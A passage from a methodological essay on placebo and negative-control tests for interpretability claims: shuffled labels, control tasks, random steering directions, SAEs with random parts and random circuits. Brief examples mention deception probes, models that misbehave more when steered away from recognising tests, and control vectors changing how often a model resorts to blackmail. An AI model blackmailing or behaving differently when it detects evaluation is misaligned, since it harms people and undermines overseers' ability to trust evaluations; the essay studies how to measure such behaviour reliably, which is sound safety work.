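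Grouping reduces statistical power, as *Multi-level block permutation* notes, because it leaves fewer possible arrangements. With six templates, three of them deceptive, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels. Swapping "honest" and "deceptive" everywhere gives the refitted probe the same accuracy, so at least two of the 20 arrangements always tie and the p-value cannot go below 0.1. Even with more groups, the shuffled scores can vary widely. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), a probe on a model of brain recordings separated Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia with an AUROC of 0.670. When the researchers shuffled the diagnoses by participant, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.106, and the p-value was 0.099.

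### Control tasks and selectivity

Whole-template shuffling resembles an older check for memorization. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the representations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. Their control task gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "cat" might be tagged as an adverb everywhere it occurred.

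An ordinary shuffle would give each occurrence of "cat" its own random tag, and no probe could predict those in new sentences. A probe can predict the control tags in new sentences if it recognizes the word and has memorized its tag. ELMo's training could not have taught it these tags, so Hewitt and Liang treat accuracy on them as a measure of how much the probe can learn by itself. They define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

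| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network scores a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on real parts of speech, but it can also learn almost any tag for almost any word. Its 97.3% is therefore poor evidence that ELMo represents grammar, since a probe could reach much of that accuracy by recognizing words and memorizing their usual tags. Shrinking the hidden layer helped with this problem and barely reduced accuracy, while dropout, the most popular way to constrain such probes, did not reliably help.

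Selectivity also changed how Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). On an untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings, the probe was almost as accurate as on the second layer (96.3%), but its selectivity was only 20.6. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the second layer reach similar accuracy while depending less on the identity of the word.

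Later researchers objected to the design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that fixed random tags make the task trivial and unlike real language, in which "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best model for such a task simply memorizes the tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that only the probe can learn the control task. Its method, which prompts the language model itself for the tags, scored 74.48% on the control task. It would therefore rank as the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

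A probe can have negative selectivity on a property that the model does represent. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), this happened for the distance between grammatically linked words, which depends more on the sentence than on the individual word. Recognizing words was easier than predicting the real labels, so the control probe was more accurate throughout training. Yet selectivity rose steadily as the model trained, which suggests that the model was learning something about the property. The size and sign of selectivity therefore depend on how hard the two tasks are, so comparing it across properties can mislead. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels given the activations, which reflects both the probe's final accuracy and the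 effort needed to reach it.

Control tasks still catch errors. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), non-linear probes for object colour put the right answer in their top ten at least 82% of the time on all six models tested. The control probes did as well or better on every model, so the paper does not report this result as a finding.

The word "control" now covers several designs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a control task as random labels assigned to inputs. If every input gets its own random label, held-out control accuracy will be near chance for any probe, so selectivity is just the real accuracy minus chance. A control can detect memorization only if its random labels follow whatever the probe might memorize, such as the word, the template or the position in a chain of reasoning. One control in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving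 Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gave all activations from the same position the same random label.

### Shuffled labels for an alignment search

The same checks apply to claims that a network carries out a particular algorithm. *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* ran them on the trained BERT that had reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 0.952 on the negation task. The accuracy fell to 0.507 when Sheng shuffled the answers that the algorithm predicts after each swap. It was 0.503 when two random binary variables replaced negation and word meaning.

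These scores are reassuring, but they are weaker evidence than the gap suggests. If they come from examples that the search did not train on, even a search with far too much freedom would score about 0.5, because nothing can predict random answers to new examples. The training loss is more informative, because it fell to 77 for the real algorithm but stayed at 680 for the shuffled answers and 2,373 for the random variables. The rotation could not fit random answers well even in training, which is evidence against the kind of overfitting that an unrestricted map allows. Sheng notes that all the wrong algorithms tested were obviously wrong, and leaves plausible alternatives for future work. One alternative could be an algorithm that gives the right answers on most sentences but uses a different variable.

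### Confounders disappear with the concept

A shuffled-label test for a probe also lacks a plausible alternative. Suppose 100 of a team's dialogues are long and 100 are short, and that 90 of the long ones but only 10 of the short ones are deceptive. A probe that detects only length will be right 90% of the time. Shuffling the labels freely also removes their link with length, so the shuffled scores fall to about 50% and the probe passes. A probe for hostile tone would also pass if the deceptive dialogues were more hostile.

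One way to test whether a model has memorized a benchmark is to train a probe to separate the benchmark's questions from questions the model has never seen. In an extreme case from Braun's simulations, the two sets differed in their surface features but the model had memorized nothing, and a test based on the probe's raw accuracy still detected a difference every time.

The medical study therefore goes too far when it concludes from its shuffles that the probe reads correctness rather than "spurious structure". The brain-recording study states that its permutations do not rule out confounding.

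A second baseline can show how much a confounder might explain. *From Behavior to Mechanism* also trained a probe on a much smaller Llama model that had read the same prompts but had not produced the responses. This probe predicted the 70B model's requests for clarification with a balanced accuracy of 0.72, probably because some prompts were more ambiguous than others. The prompts alone could therefore account for 22 of the 37 points by which the original probe beat chance. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) pairs its shuffled labels with a simpler baseline, a classifier that uses only short strings of characters from the text.

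Researchers can also hold the confounder fixed during the shuffle. If the team with long and short dialogues shuffles labels only among dialogues of the same length, 90 of the long ones will still be labeled deceptive after every shuffle. The length-reading probe will score 90% each time, and its p-value will be close to 1. A probe that reads deception will lose accuracy, because the shuffle moves the labels to the wrong dialogues within each length.

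*Learning to Read Out* (2026) does this for categories of words, using groups matched on frequency, length and several other characteristics. The position study shuffled its real labels within each position. All 50 of its main probes still did better than their controls, by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 in AUROC, so they detected more than position.

This method works only if researchers can identify the confounder and it doesn't match the label perfectly. If every deceptive dialogue were long and every honest one short, shuffling labels among dialogues of similar length would change nothing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls such complete agreement between two labels "perfect aliasing". The only remedy is to collect examples in which the two labels differ.

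### Replacing parts of the input

A team that does not know which confounder to suspect can look for the parts of the input that affect the score. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) introduces the Interpretability Randomization Test for this. The test randomizes parts of one input and leaves the labels unchanged.

Let *f*(*x*) be the model's output for input *x*. To test one feature, such as a word, the researcher draws *K* replacements from a distribution that fits the rest of the input but carries no information about the original word. The p-value formula is the same as for shuffled labels, with *K* in place of *B* and *k* as the number of replacements that give an output of at least *f*(*x*).

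The null hypothesis is that the original output is no higher than the outputs such replacements tend to produce. A stricter null hypothesis, that the word has no effect at all, would be useless because changing any input to a neural network changes its output at least slightly.

Testing every word in a text produces many p-values, so Burns and colleagues control the false discovery rate with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. They sort the *N* p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest *i* for which the *i*th p-value is at most *iα*/*N*, and report the first *i* features as important, where *α* is the false discovery rate the researcher will tolerate.

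They set *α* at 20% and tried the test on simulated data where they knew the right answers. For a small neural network with independent inputs, 14% of the reported features were false discoveries, and the test found 98% of the important ones. With correlated inputs, it found 72%. For a model built from sharp thresholds with correlated inputs, it found none of the important features. The number of draws may partly explain this. With 100 features and 100 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, and at least five features must reach it before the procedure can report any.

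The replacements also have to be realistic. Burns and colleagues used a faster version of the test, with only one or two draws per feature, on an image classifier and a BERT model that classified film reviews. For the reviews, a second BERT filled in the missing words, and the test picked out words such as "terrible" and "wonderful". In a photograph of an airship, the test wrongly marked a patch of empty sky as important because a program had repainted the patch badly.

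Because *f* can be any function of the input, a safety team could use a deception probe's score as *f*. If the words with significant effects were all in the system prompt, the team could reasonably suspect that the probe responds to the instruction to deceive.

### Outcomes the probe should not predict

A placebo outcome tests a suspected confounder more directly. The team keeps the fitted probe and checks whether its score also predicts a property such as length or topic. If deceptive dialogues really are longer, even a probe that detects deception should predict length to some extent, so it helps to look only at honest dialogues, where deception cannot explain differences in score. If long honest dialogues score higher than short ones, the probe responds to length or to something correlated with it.

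Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turns the comparison into a formal test. Discriminant validity is a term from psychological measurement, and means that a measure does not capture things it is not supposed to measure. Coston first converts the model's scores into probabilities separately for the intended outcome and the placebo outcome, using data set aside for this. For each example *i*, the test then computes

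Δᵢ = error in predicting the placebo outcome − error in predicting the intended outcome,

and checks whether these differences tend to be above zero. The null hypothesis is that the model predicts the placebo outcome at least as well as the intended one. As in an equivalence test, the researcher needs evidence to pass, and a small sample usually leads to an inconclusive result.

Coston tried the test on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and college grades. The model passed with gender as the placebo outcome but failed with race. A version trained to hide race also failed with race.

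The result for race is hard to interpret because 93% of the people in the data were white. A forecast that gave everyone a 93% chance of being white would have an average log loss (a standard measure of error) of about 0.25, while one that gave everyone a 50% chance of having above-median grades would have a loss of 0.69. Converting the scores into probabilities does not remove this difference, so a model could fail on race without containing any information about it. A team testing a deception probe can avoid this problem by choosing examples so that the placebo outcome is as evenly balanced as the deception labels.

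For the benchmark problem, Braun uses a placebo that keeps the confounder. Braun divides questions the model has never seen into two halves that differ in surface features, then trains a probe to tell the halves apart. Because the model can't have memorized these questions, the probe's accuracy at each layer estimates what surface differences alone contribute. Braun subtracts this from the real probe's accuracy and tests how the remainder changes with depth. In one set of simulations with no memorization, the test's false positive rate was 72% without the correction and 5% with it.

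On real models the correction was noisy. When Braun divided the questions in different ways, the placebo estimate varied 1.3 to 1.56 times as much as the shuffled results did. One audit had a p-value of 0.0075 when the calculation treated the placebo estimate as exact. After Braun included the estimate's uncertainty, the p-value rose to 0.0745.

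## Testing against fake concepts, random directions and random features

Researchers can also leave the network and the labels unchanged and replace what the tool found. If a "deception" vector changes a model's behaviour, they add a vector with no particular meaning and measure its effect. If a feature or circuit seems to explain a behaviour, they measure how well a random one explains it. These placebos test specificity, which means that an effect comes from the named concept and not from any comparable disturbance or correlated concept.

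### Concepts made from random images

An early version of this test comes from work on image classifiers. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, wanted to measure how much a concept such as "striped" matters when a network recognizes zebras. They collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets by their activations at one layer. The vector *v* perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector. For each zebra photograph *x*, they compute

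*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*x*)·*v*,

where ∇*h*(*x*) is the gradient of the "zebra" score with respect to the layer's activations. *S*(*x*) is positive if a small step towards "striped" would raise the score. The concept's overall score is the share of zebra photographs for which *S*(*x*) is positive.

Even a random set of pictures produces a concept vector. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the vector many times, typically 500, with new random pictures as counterexamples each time. They use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. A meaningless direction should average 0.5, because a vector *v* and its opposite −*v* are equally likely and their scores add up to one. In one network, "dotted" had scored high for zebras at one layer. That result failed the test, and "striped" was the most important concept wherever the vectors passed.

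The test's weakness is that each refit uses new counterexamples but the same concept pictures. If someone picks 30 random pictures and treats them as a concept, every refitted vector will point partly towards whatever those 30 happen to have in common. If the scores for this fake concept average 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average after 20 refits is 1.1 standard errors from 0.5, which is unremarkable. After 500 refits it is 5.6 standard errors away, even though the 30 pictures are still the same. It would be safer to draw many fake concepts, each from a fresh set of random pictures, and rank the real concept among them. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a test closer to this, which compares the average sensitivity for the concept's pictures with the average for random pictures.

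If the striped pictures also share something else, such as grass in the background, the vector can pass a test against random pictures because of the grass rather than the stripes. Kim and colleagues offer a stricter comparison, in which they fit the vector to separate striped pictures from dotted and meshed ones. This keeps anything that all the texture pictures have in common out of the vector.

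As a positive control, they also trained four networks on photographs with captions printed on them, and varied how often the captions were right. They tested the networks on photographs without captions to estimate how much each one relied on the picture and how much on the caption. The concept scores closely matched these estimates.

### Choosing a control vector

In steering experiments, the placebo is a control vector that researchers add at the same layer and with the same length as the real vector. They can make this control vector in at least four ways.

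| Control vector | What it shares with the real vector | What the real vector shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian direction | Length | The effect does not come from just any push of this size |
| Direction matched to the spread of real activations | Length, and a tendency to lie where activations vary most | Pushing along heavily used directions is not enough |
| Random SAE feature | Length, and a direction learned from the model's own activations | Pushing a single learned feature is not enough |
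| Vector from unrelated contrast pairs | Length, the method of construction, and a real difference in meaning | Adding just any concept in this way is not enough |

A researcher makes a Gaussian direction by drawing each coordinate independently from a normal distribution and rescaling the resulting vector. In *d* dimensions, this vector typically has a cosine of about 1/√*d* with any given direction. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine is about 0.016, so a control vector of length 10 moves the activations by only about 0.16 along any one direction that later layers respond to. Most of the change is along directions that may have little effect on the model's output.

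Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. To match this, a researcher can estimate their covariance matrix Σ from a large sample of text, draw vectors from a Gaussian distribution with that covariance, and rescale them. These matched directions are usually a harder placebo to beat than directions drawn from a Gaussian with equal variance in every dimension. If ten of the 4,096 dimensions account for half the variance, a matched direction has around half of its squared length in those ten, compared with an average of 0.24% for an equal-variance direction.

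A random SAE feature should be more meaningful than a fake concept or a random direction, because the SAE learned it from the model's activations. But the feature might be active only on rare text, such as lists of Korean place names, and adding it to an unrelated conversation could confuse the model in an unusual way. It might also happen to be related to the behaviour under study. Such a feature would ruin an experiment if it were the only control, but would do little harm if it were one of 50 controls.

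Vectors from unrelated contrast pairs are usually the hardest of the four to beat. If the real vector contrasts prompts that look like tests with prompts that don't, a control could contrast formal with casual writing. The control then includes everything the method itself adds to a vector, and it changes something the model represents. This matters for safety claims because control vectors have changed how often a model resorts to blackmail in a test. The directions that Eftekharizadeh fitted to scrambled labels are a little easier to beat. They come from the same texts as the real direction but don't reflect a consistent difference in meaning.

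A control can also be too close to the real concept. A vector that contrasts exams with homework might suppress a model's recognition of tests, so the real vector could work as claimed and still not outperform it. Researchers therefore need control pairs that resemble the real ones in length, style and topic but differ in a way that should be unrelated to the concept. Using several such contrasts is safer than using one, since nobody can be sure in advance which are unrelated.

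### One control vector or nineteen

Suppose a company steers its model away from recognizing tests, and the rate of misbehaviour rises from 2% to 9%. Steering with one control vector of the same length raises it only to 4%. The real vector ranks first of two, which would happen half the time if it were just another control, so the p-value is 0.5, the lowest that a single control allows.

If all 19 control vectors give less than 9%, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. If two of the 19 reach 9%, it rises to 3/20, or 0.15. A p-value of 0.01 requires at least 99 control vectors. The company has to repeat any search over strengths for each control, as with the choice of layer for a probe.

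Running more prompts cannot make up for having too few vectors. With 10,000 prompts per vector, the company could show beyond reasonable doubt that the 9% and 4% rates differ, but almost any two vectors have different effects if measured precisely enough. The company claims that its vector is unusual among vectors, so its sample size is the number of vectors it tests, just as the sample size for dialogues built from shared templates is the number of templates.

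The hypothesis that a small p-value rejects depends on the kind of control. Outperforming Gaussian directions, like outperforming random networks, rejects a hypothesis that nobody believed, because the company built its vector from real text. Outperforming unrelated contrast pairs is more informative, because it rejects the hypothesis that the contrast between tests and ordinary use is no more relevant to misbehaviour than other contrasts are.

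Corrections for multiple testing require even more placebos. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had too few resamples for one family of comparisons in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, which compared probes with predictors that used only the text. The family contained 1,300 tests, each with 10,000 resamples of the data. The smallest possible p-value was 1/10,001, or about 0.0001, but the strictest threshold was 0.05/1,300, or about 0.00004, so no effect could have been significant, however large. They noticed this and did not treat the lack of significance as evidence that the probes had no advantage.

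### Random directions that change behaviour

Steering with a random direction can change a model's output, so an effect from the real direction is not necessarily meaningful. Jung and colleagues showed this in an experiment where OLMo-3.1-32B, an open language model, wrote long stories. They trained a probe to predict whether the next event in a story would change the relationship between characters. They then added the probe's direction to the activations, or subtracted it, throughout the writing of new stories. As a control, they added one random direction of the same length, at right angles to the probe's direction. Another language model labelled the events without information about which stories had been steered. They compared the average share of social events in the steered stories with the share in stories written without steering.

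| Vector added | Change at strength 16 | Change at strength 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Towards social events | +17.13 points | +26.07 points |
| Away from social events | −24.36 points | −32.70 points |
| Random direction | −6.58 points | −7.81 points |

With 100 stories per condition, the random direction's effect was distinguishable from zero at both strengths. It was about a quarter as large as the effect of steering away from social events. A researcher who compared that steering only with unsteered stories would have attributed the whole drop to the probe's direction, although a random direction could produce part of it. The real effects were still clearly larger. Measured against the random direction, they were +23.70 and −17.78 points at strength 16, and +33.88 and −24.88 points at strength 32.

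Jung and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for these comparisons, but the unit of analysis is the story. The tests therefore show that this direction differs from one other direction, but not that it is unusual among directions, and they accordingly call their control "limited". They also added the random direction with only one sign, so its effect could come from disturbing the model in general, or the random direction may happen to be related to social events.

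Comparing the effects of adding and subtracting the real vector provides better evidence. Damage unrelated to the concept should move the outcome the same way in both cases. In OLMo at strength 16, the part of the effect that reverses with the sign is 20.7 points (half the difference between the two effects), and the part that does not is −3.6 points (half their sum). Most of the effect therefore depends on whether researchers add or subtract the vector.

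But in a pilot on Gemma-4-31B, another model, adding and subtracting the vector at strength 8 both lowered the share of social events, by 11.7 and 13.9 points respectively. Most of these stories had degenerated, for example into repetition. At strength 16, all 30 stories broke down with either sign, but none did with the random direction of the same length. Matching the length was not enough, because a control that disrupts the model too little makes the real vector look more special than it is. One remedy is to adjust each control's strength until it changes the model's next-word probabilities on ordinary text as much as the real vector does.

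Random directions become much more powerful if researchers tune them. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, replaced the usual fixed strength with one that depends on the context. At each layer they add

(*c*·*h* + *b*)*d*,

where *h* is the current activation, *d* is the steering direction, and *c* and *b* are numbers that they train on ten examples of the desired behaviour. They tested this on 11 tasks, such as reasoning step by step or answering in C++ without an instruction to do so. These are the average accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B:

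| Direction | Fixed strength | Strength trained to depend on context |
|---|---|---|
| From a probe | 65.1% | 86.5% |
| Random (Gaussian) | 32.0% | 72.4% |
| A single neuron | 29.0% | 64.0% |

A random direction with trained strengths did better on this model than the probe's direction with a fixed strength. This is probably because *c* has thousands of trained numbers in every layer, so training can put information about the task into when and how strongly to push. The direction then only has to carry that signal to later layers. Successful steering with trained strengths is therefore weak evidence that the direction represents the task.

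The probe's direction still beat the random one, but by 14 points instead of 33. Hsu and colleagues could see this only because they trained the strengths separately for each random direction. Comparing the probe's direction at trained strengths with a random direction at a fixed strength would have given a gap of 54 points, mostly because of the training.

They also tested how well the directions detect concepts, predicting whether a prompt contained the concept only from how far its activation lies along a direction. Guessing gives about 50% accuracy. At the best layer for each task, random Gaussian directions averaged 87% to 95%, depending on the model, and the probes' directions averaged 98% to 99%. Prompts that ask for C++ and prompts that ask for Python probably have such different activations that many directions separate them at some layer. The gap was much larger when accuracy was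 averaged over all layers. On Qwen2.5-7B, the random directions scored 66% and the probes' directions 96%. A direction reported only as reaching 92% accuracy at its best layer may therefore be no better than a random one.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Random features can replace the learned ones in a sparse autoencoder too. Earlier researchers trained SAEs on random transformers, but here the language model stays intact and part of the SAE is random. An SAE has an encoder, which determines how active each feature is, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction. If feature *j* has activity *z*ⱼ and direction *d*ⱼ, the SAE approximates an activation *x* as

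*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ,

with most of the activities equal to zero.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared fully trained SAEs with three placebos:

- With a frozen decoder, each feature keeps a random direction, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- With a frozen encoder, a random projection of the activations determines when each feature is active. The SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
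- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move during training, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

They trained each version on 500 million tokens and scored it on the tests that researchers commonly use to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. Sparse probing checks how well the single best feature identifies a concept such as a profession or a programming language. Causal editing swaps feature activities between two prompts, for instance to make the model place Paris in Japan. Its score is the average of how often the edit works and how often it leaves other facts alone, such as the language that Parisians speak. These are the results for one popular type of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

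| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (share of variance explained) | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Sparse probing (chance is 0.5) | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues also calculated description scores for 200 features from each SAE. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. They conclude that the placebos match fully trained SAEs, so good scores on these tests do not prove that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

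Defenders of SAEs have several answers to Korznikov and colleagues, some from the paper's own appendix. There, the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds on three layers of two models. The fully trained SAEs did significantly better than the placebos in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The paper's summary also uses the figures from whichever placebo did best on each test, but no single placebo matched the trained SAE on every test. The frozen decoder came close on sparse probing but did badly on causal editing, while the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse.

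A more basic objection is that two of the placebos still train the encoder. Sparse probing and the description test depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Freezing the decoder therefore removes little of what these tests measure, and the comparison between 0.90 and 0.88 is between two SAEs with trained encoders. The SAE with a frozen encoder is the proper placebo here, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its features had a description score above 0.7. On sparse probing, its random features scored 0.138 above chance, which is still more than half of the trained SAE's 0.221. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results partly to the number of features. This SAE has 73,728, and some of them will match any given concept by chance.

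The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A vector of length 1 whose cosine with its starting point is 0.8 has a component of length 0.6 in a learned direction. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of only 0.02, so 0.6 leaves plenty of room to learn. Korznikov and colleagues partly answer this objection by raising the minimum cosine to 0.95, which cuts the learned component to about 0.3. The sparse probing score then fell only from 0.659 to 0.637, and the causal editing score from 0.728 to 0.681.

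The causal editing test has little power to distinguish a good SAE from a useless one on Llama-3-8B. In one setting, an SAE with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and its sparse probing was exactly at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. An edit that does nothing would score about 0.5, because it leaves all the other facts alone. The frozen decoder's score of 0.554 on Gemma is therefore also close to that of no editing at all.

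The experiment also shows that no type of random direction is always the strongest placebo. When Korznikov and colleagues matched the frozen decoder's directions to the spread of real activations, the variance explained by the SAE rose from 43% to 57%, but when they did the same to the frozen encoder, it fell from 48% to 11%. A researcher who is unsure which type is stronger can run both.

In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9%, so that version of the task was possible, but the other three recovered almost none. This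 is a failed positive control for reconstruction scores, since an SAE can reconstruct activations well from the wrong features. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those in real text.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new type of SAE train all three placebos on the same data and report the gap on each test. This is sound advice if readers give the most weight to the placebo that removes what the test measures.

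Another way to check whether features are real is to retrain the SAE and see whether they reappear. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5 million to 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Even with 5 million tokens, reconstruction and sparse probing were close to the reference. But for one SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features had a close one-to-one match in the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million.

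These percentages do not mean that the remaining features are noise. Earlier researchers had found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts also learn substantially different features, so 100% is not a realistic target. Ghosh and colleagues cite evidence that the unstable features tend to fall within the same small subspaces each time, so different SAEs may divide up the same information differently. This is reassuring about SAEs as a whole but not about any single feature. A company whose safety case relies on a feature for deception should check that a similar feature appears in a second SAE, and that its own feature stays active when the text is reworded. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that rare features often switch off under paraphrase, even in SAEs with better reconstruction.

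### Random circuits

A circuit is a claim about which connections in a network carry out a task, so the natural placebo is a random set of connections. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed tests of this kind and applied them to six circuits. Researchers had found four of these in trained language models:

- The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".
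- The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.
- The indirect object circuit predicts "Mary" after a sentence in which Mary and John go for a walk and John gives an apple to someone.
- The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

The other two were positive controls, which programmers had built into small networks by hand.

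To run a circuit alone, a researcher has to replace the activations passing through the connections outside it. Shi and colleagues mainly used activations from a similar prompt that lacked the crucial information. For the greater-than task, they changed 1973 to 1901, so that nearly any ending would give a later year. A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the full model on each example.

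For their main comparison, they built 100 random circuits by joining random paths from the network's input to its output until each circuit reached a chosen size. They then tested whether the real circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of them. With 100 random circuits and a 5% threshold, the real circuit has to beat 96. All four discovered circuits beat much larger random circuits. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits 30% of the size of the whole model, and the indirect object and greater-than circuits beat random circuits 90% of its size.

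Three stricter tests check whether a circuit has the properties of an ideal one. Equivalence means the circuit has a 40% to 60% chance of outperforming the full model on a given example. Independence means that after researchers remove the circuit, the remaining model's performance is unrelated to the full model's. Minimality means the circuit contains no unnecessary connections.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
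|---|---|---|---|
| Two built by hand | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Docstring | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Indirect object | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Greater-than | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The failures are more informative than the passes. In the tests for equivalence and independence, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, and the circuit passes unless the data show otherwise. A small dataset therefore makes passing easier, as in an ordinary placebo test. Hartman and Hidalgo's equivalence test reverses the null hypothesis, despite the shared name. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often their tests miss a real violation. The two circuits that failed every test were in GPT-2 small, while the induction and docstring circuits came from toy models.

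The minimality test uses random paths as placebos. Nobody knows in advance which connections in a circuit are unnecessary, so Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit and assume that it is useless. They remove a connection from that path, measure how much performance changes, and repeat this at least 1,000 times. They count a connection in the real circuit as unnecessary if removing it changes performance no more than removing most of the random ones does. They could remove about half of the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of the indirect object circuit, with little loss of faithfulness.

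Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. But when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, removing the docstring circuit no longer did significantly more damage. Removing the indirect object or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when Shi and colleagues replaced the removed activations with activations from a similar prompt. This did not happen when they used zeros instead, so the damage from removing a circuit depends partly on what replaces it.

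Shi and colleagues also found, as others had, that circuits are not robust to changes in the experimental set-up. Comparing a circuit with random ones cannot detect this problem, because a circuit could outperform all 100 and still look quite different if the researchers had used other prompts or another way to fill the gaps left by removed connections. To check, they would have to repeat the search on new samples of prompts and see which connections reappear.

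The comparison is also uneven because researchers searched for the real circuit but picked the others at random. If the real circuit outperforms the random ones, the search found connections that matter for the task, which is little to expect of a search designed to find them. A fairer placebo would apply the same search to a made-up task, such as giving arbitrary answers to the same prompts, and measure how faithfully the resulting circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on the real task.

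## Deciding whether a claim has passed

Beating a set of placebos can mean less than it seems. Researchers may have counted the same evidence many times, picked the best of a thousand components, or beaten the placebos by a margin too small to matter. A null result is also hard to interpret, because a tool that doesn't work would find nothing too.

### Counting the right units

The right unit for counting sample size depends on what the claim is supposed to cover. A claim about the effect of training needs many random networks, a claim about a steering vector needs many directions, and a claim about a model's behaviour needs many prompts. Tokens are almost never the right unit, because hundreds of them can come from one conversation and share its topic, style and instructions.

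*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses clusters of prompts as its unit of analysis because a model's answers to the same prompt resemble one another. One of its measurements has 670 rows but only 52 clusters. In another, counting rows would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold. If the extra rows added no information, the standard error would then be more than ten times too small. The estimate would stay the same, so the mistake would be hard to spot. The paper reports that a few of its own statistics still use rows as the unit.

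Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, tested whether Mistral-7B, a small language model, uses its internal representations of demographic groups when it predicts their survey answers. For each type of group, Robbani swapped activations between 12 pairs of groups on 20 questions. This gives 240 results but only 12 units, because all 20 questions for a pair involve the same two groups. If the swaps do nothing, each pair's average effect is as likely to be negative as positive. Robbani therefore compared the real result with the results from all 2¹² = 4,096 ways of assigning signs to the 12 averages.

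Prompt wording is easy to overlook as a unit. Researchers often measure evaluation awareness by subtracting a model's average activations on prompts that look like ordinary use from its average activations on prompts that announce a test. They then score how well this direction separates other test prompts from real requests. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, combined them into 36 pairs, and put identical tasks inside them. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between model size and score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending only on which pair was used.

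Noël also estimated how much of the difference between models' scores would carry over to new prompts and test items, on a scale from 0 to 1. With one pair of prompts, the figure was 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited prompt pairs would raise it to 0.541. These estimates are rough because they rest on four models, but the gap is so large that a study with 10,000 test items and one pair of prompts is best treated as having a sample of one.

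### Correcting for a search

Robbani also searched Mistral-7B's 1,024 attention heads (parts of a layer that move information between tokens) for the one whose representation of the groups best matched real differences in opinion. With that many heads, at least one will match fairly well by luck. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) adds that heads in one layer share their inputs, so treating them as independent overcounts the evidence.

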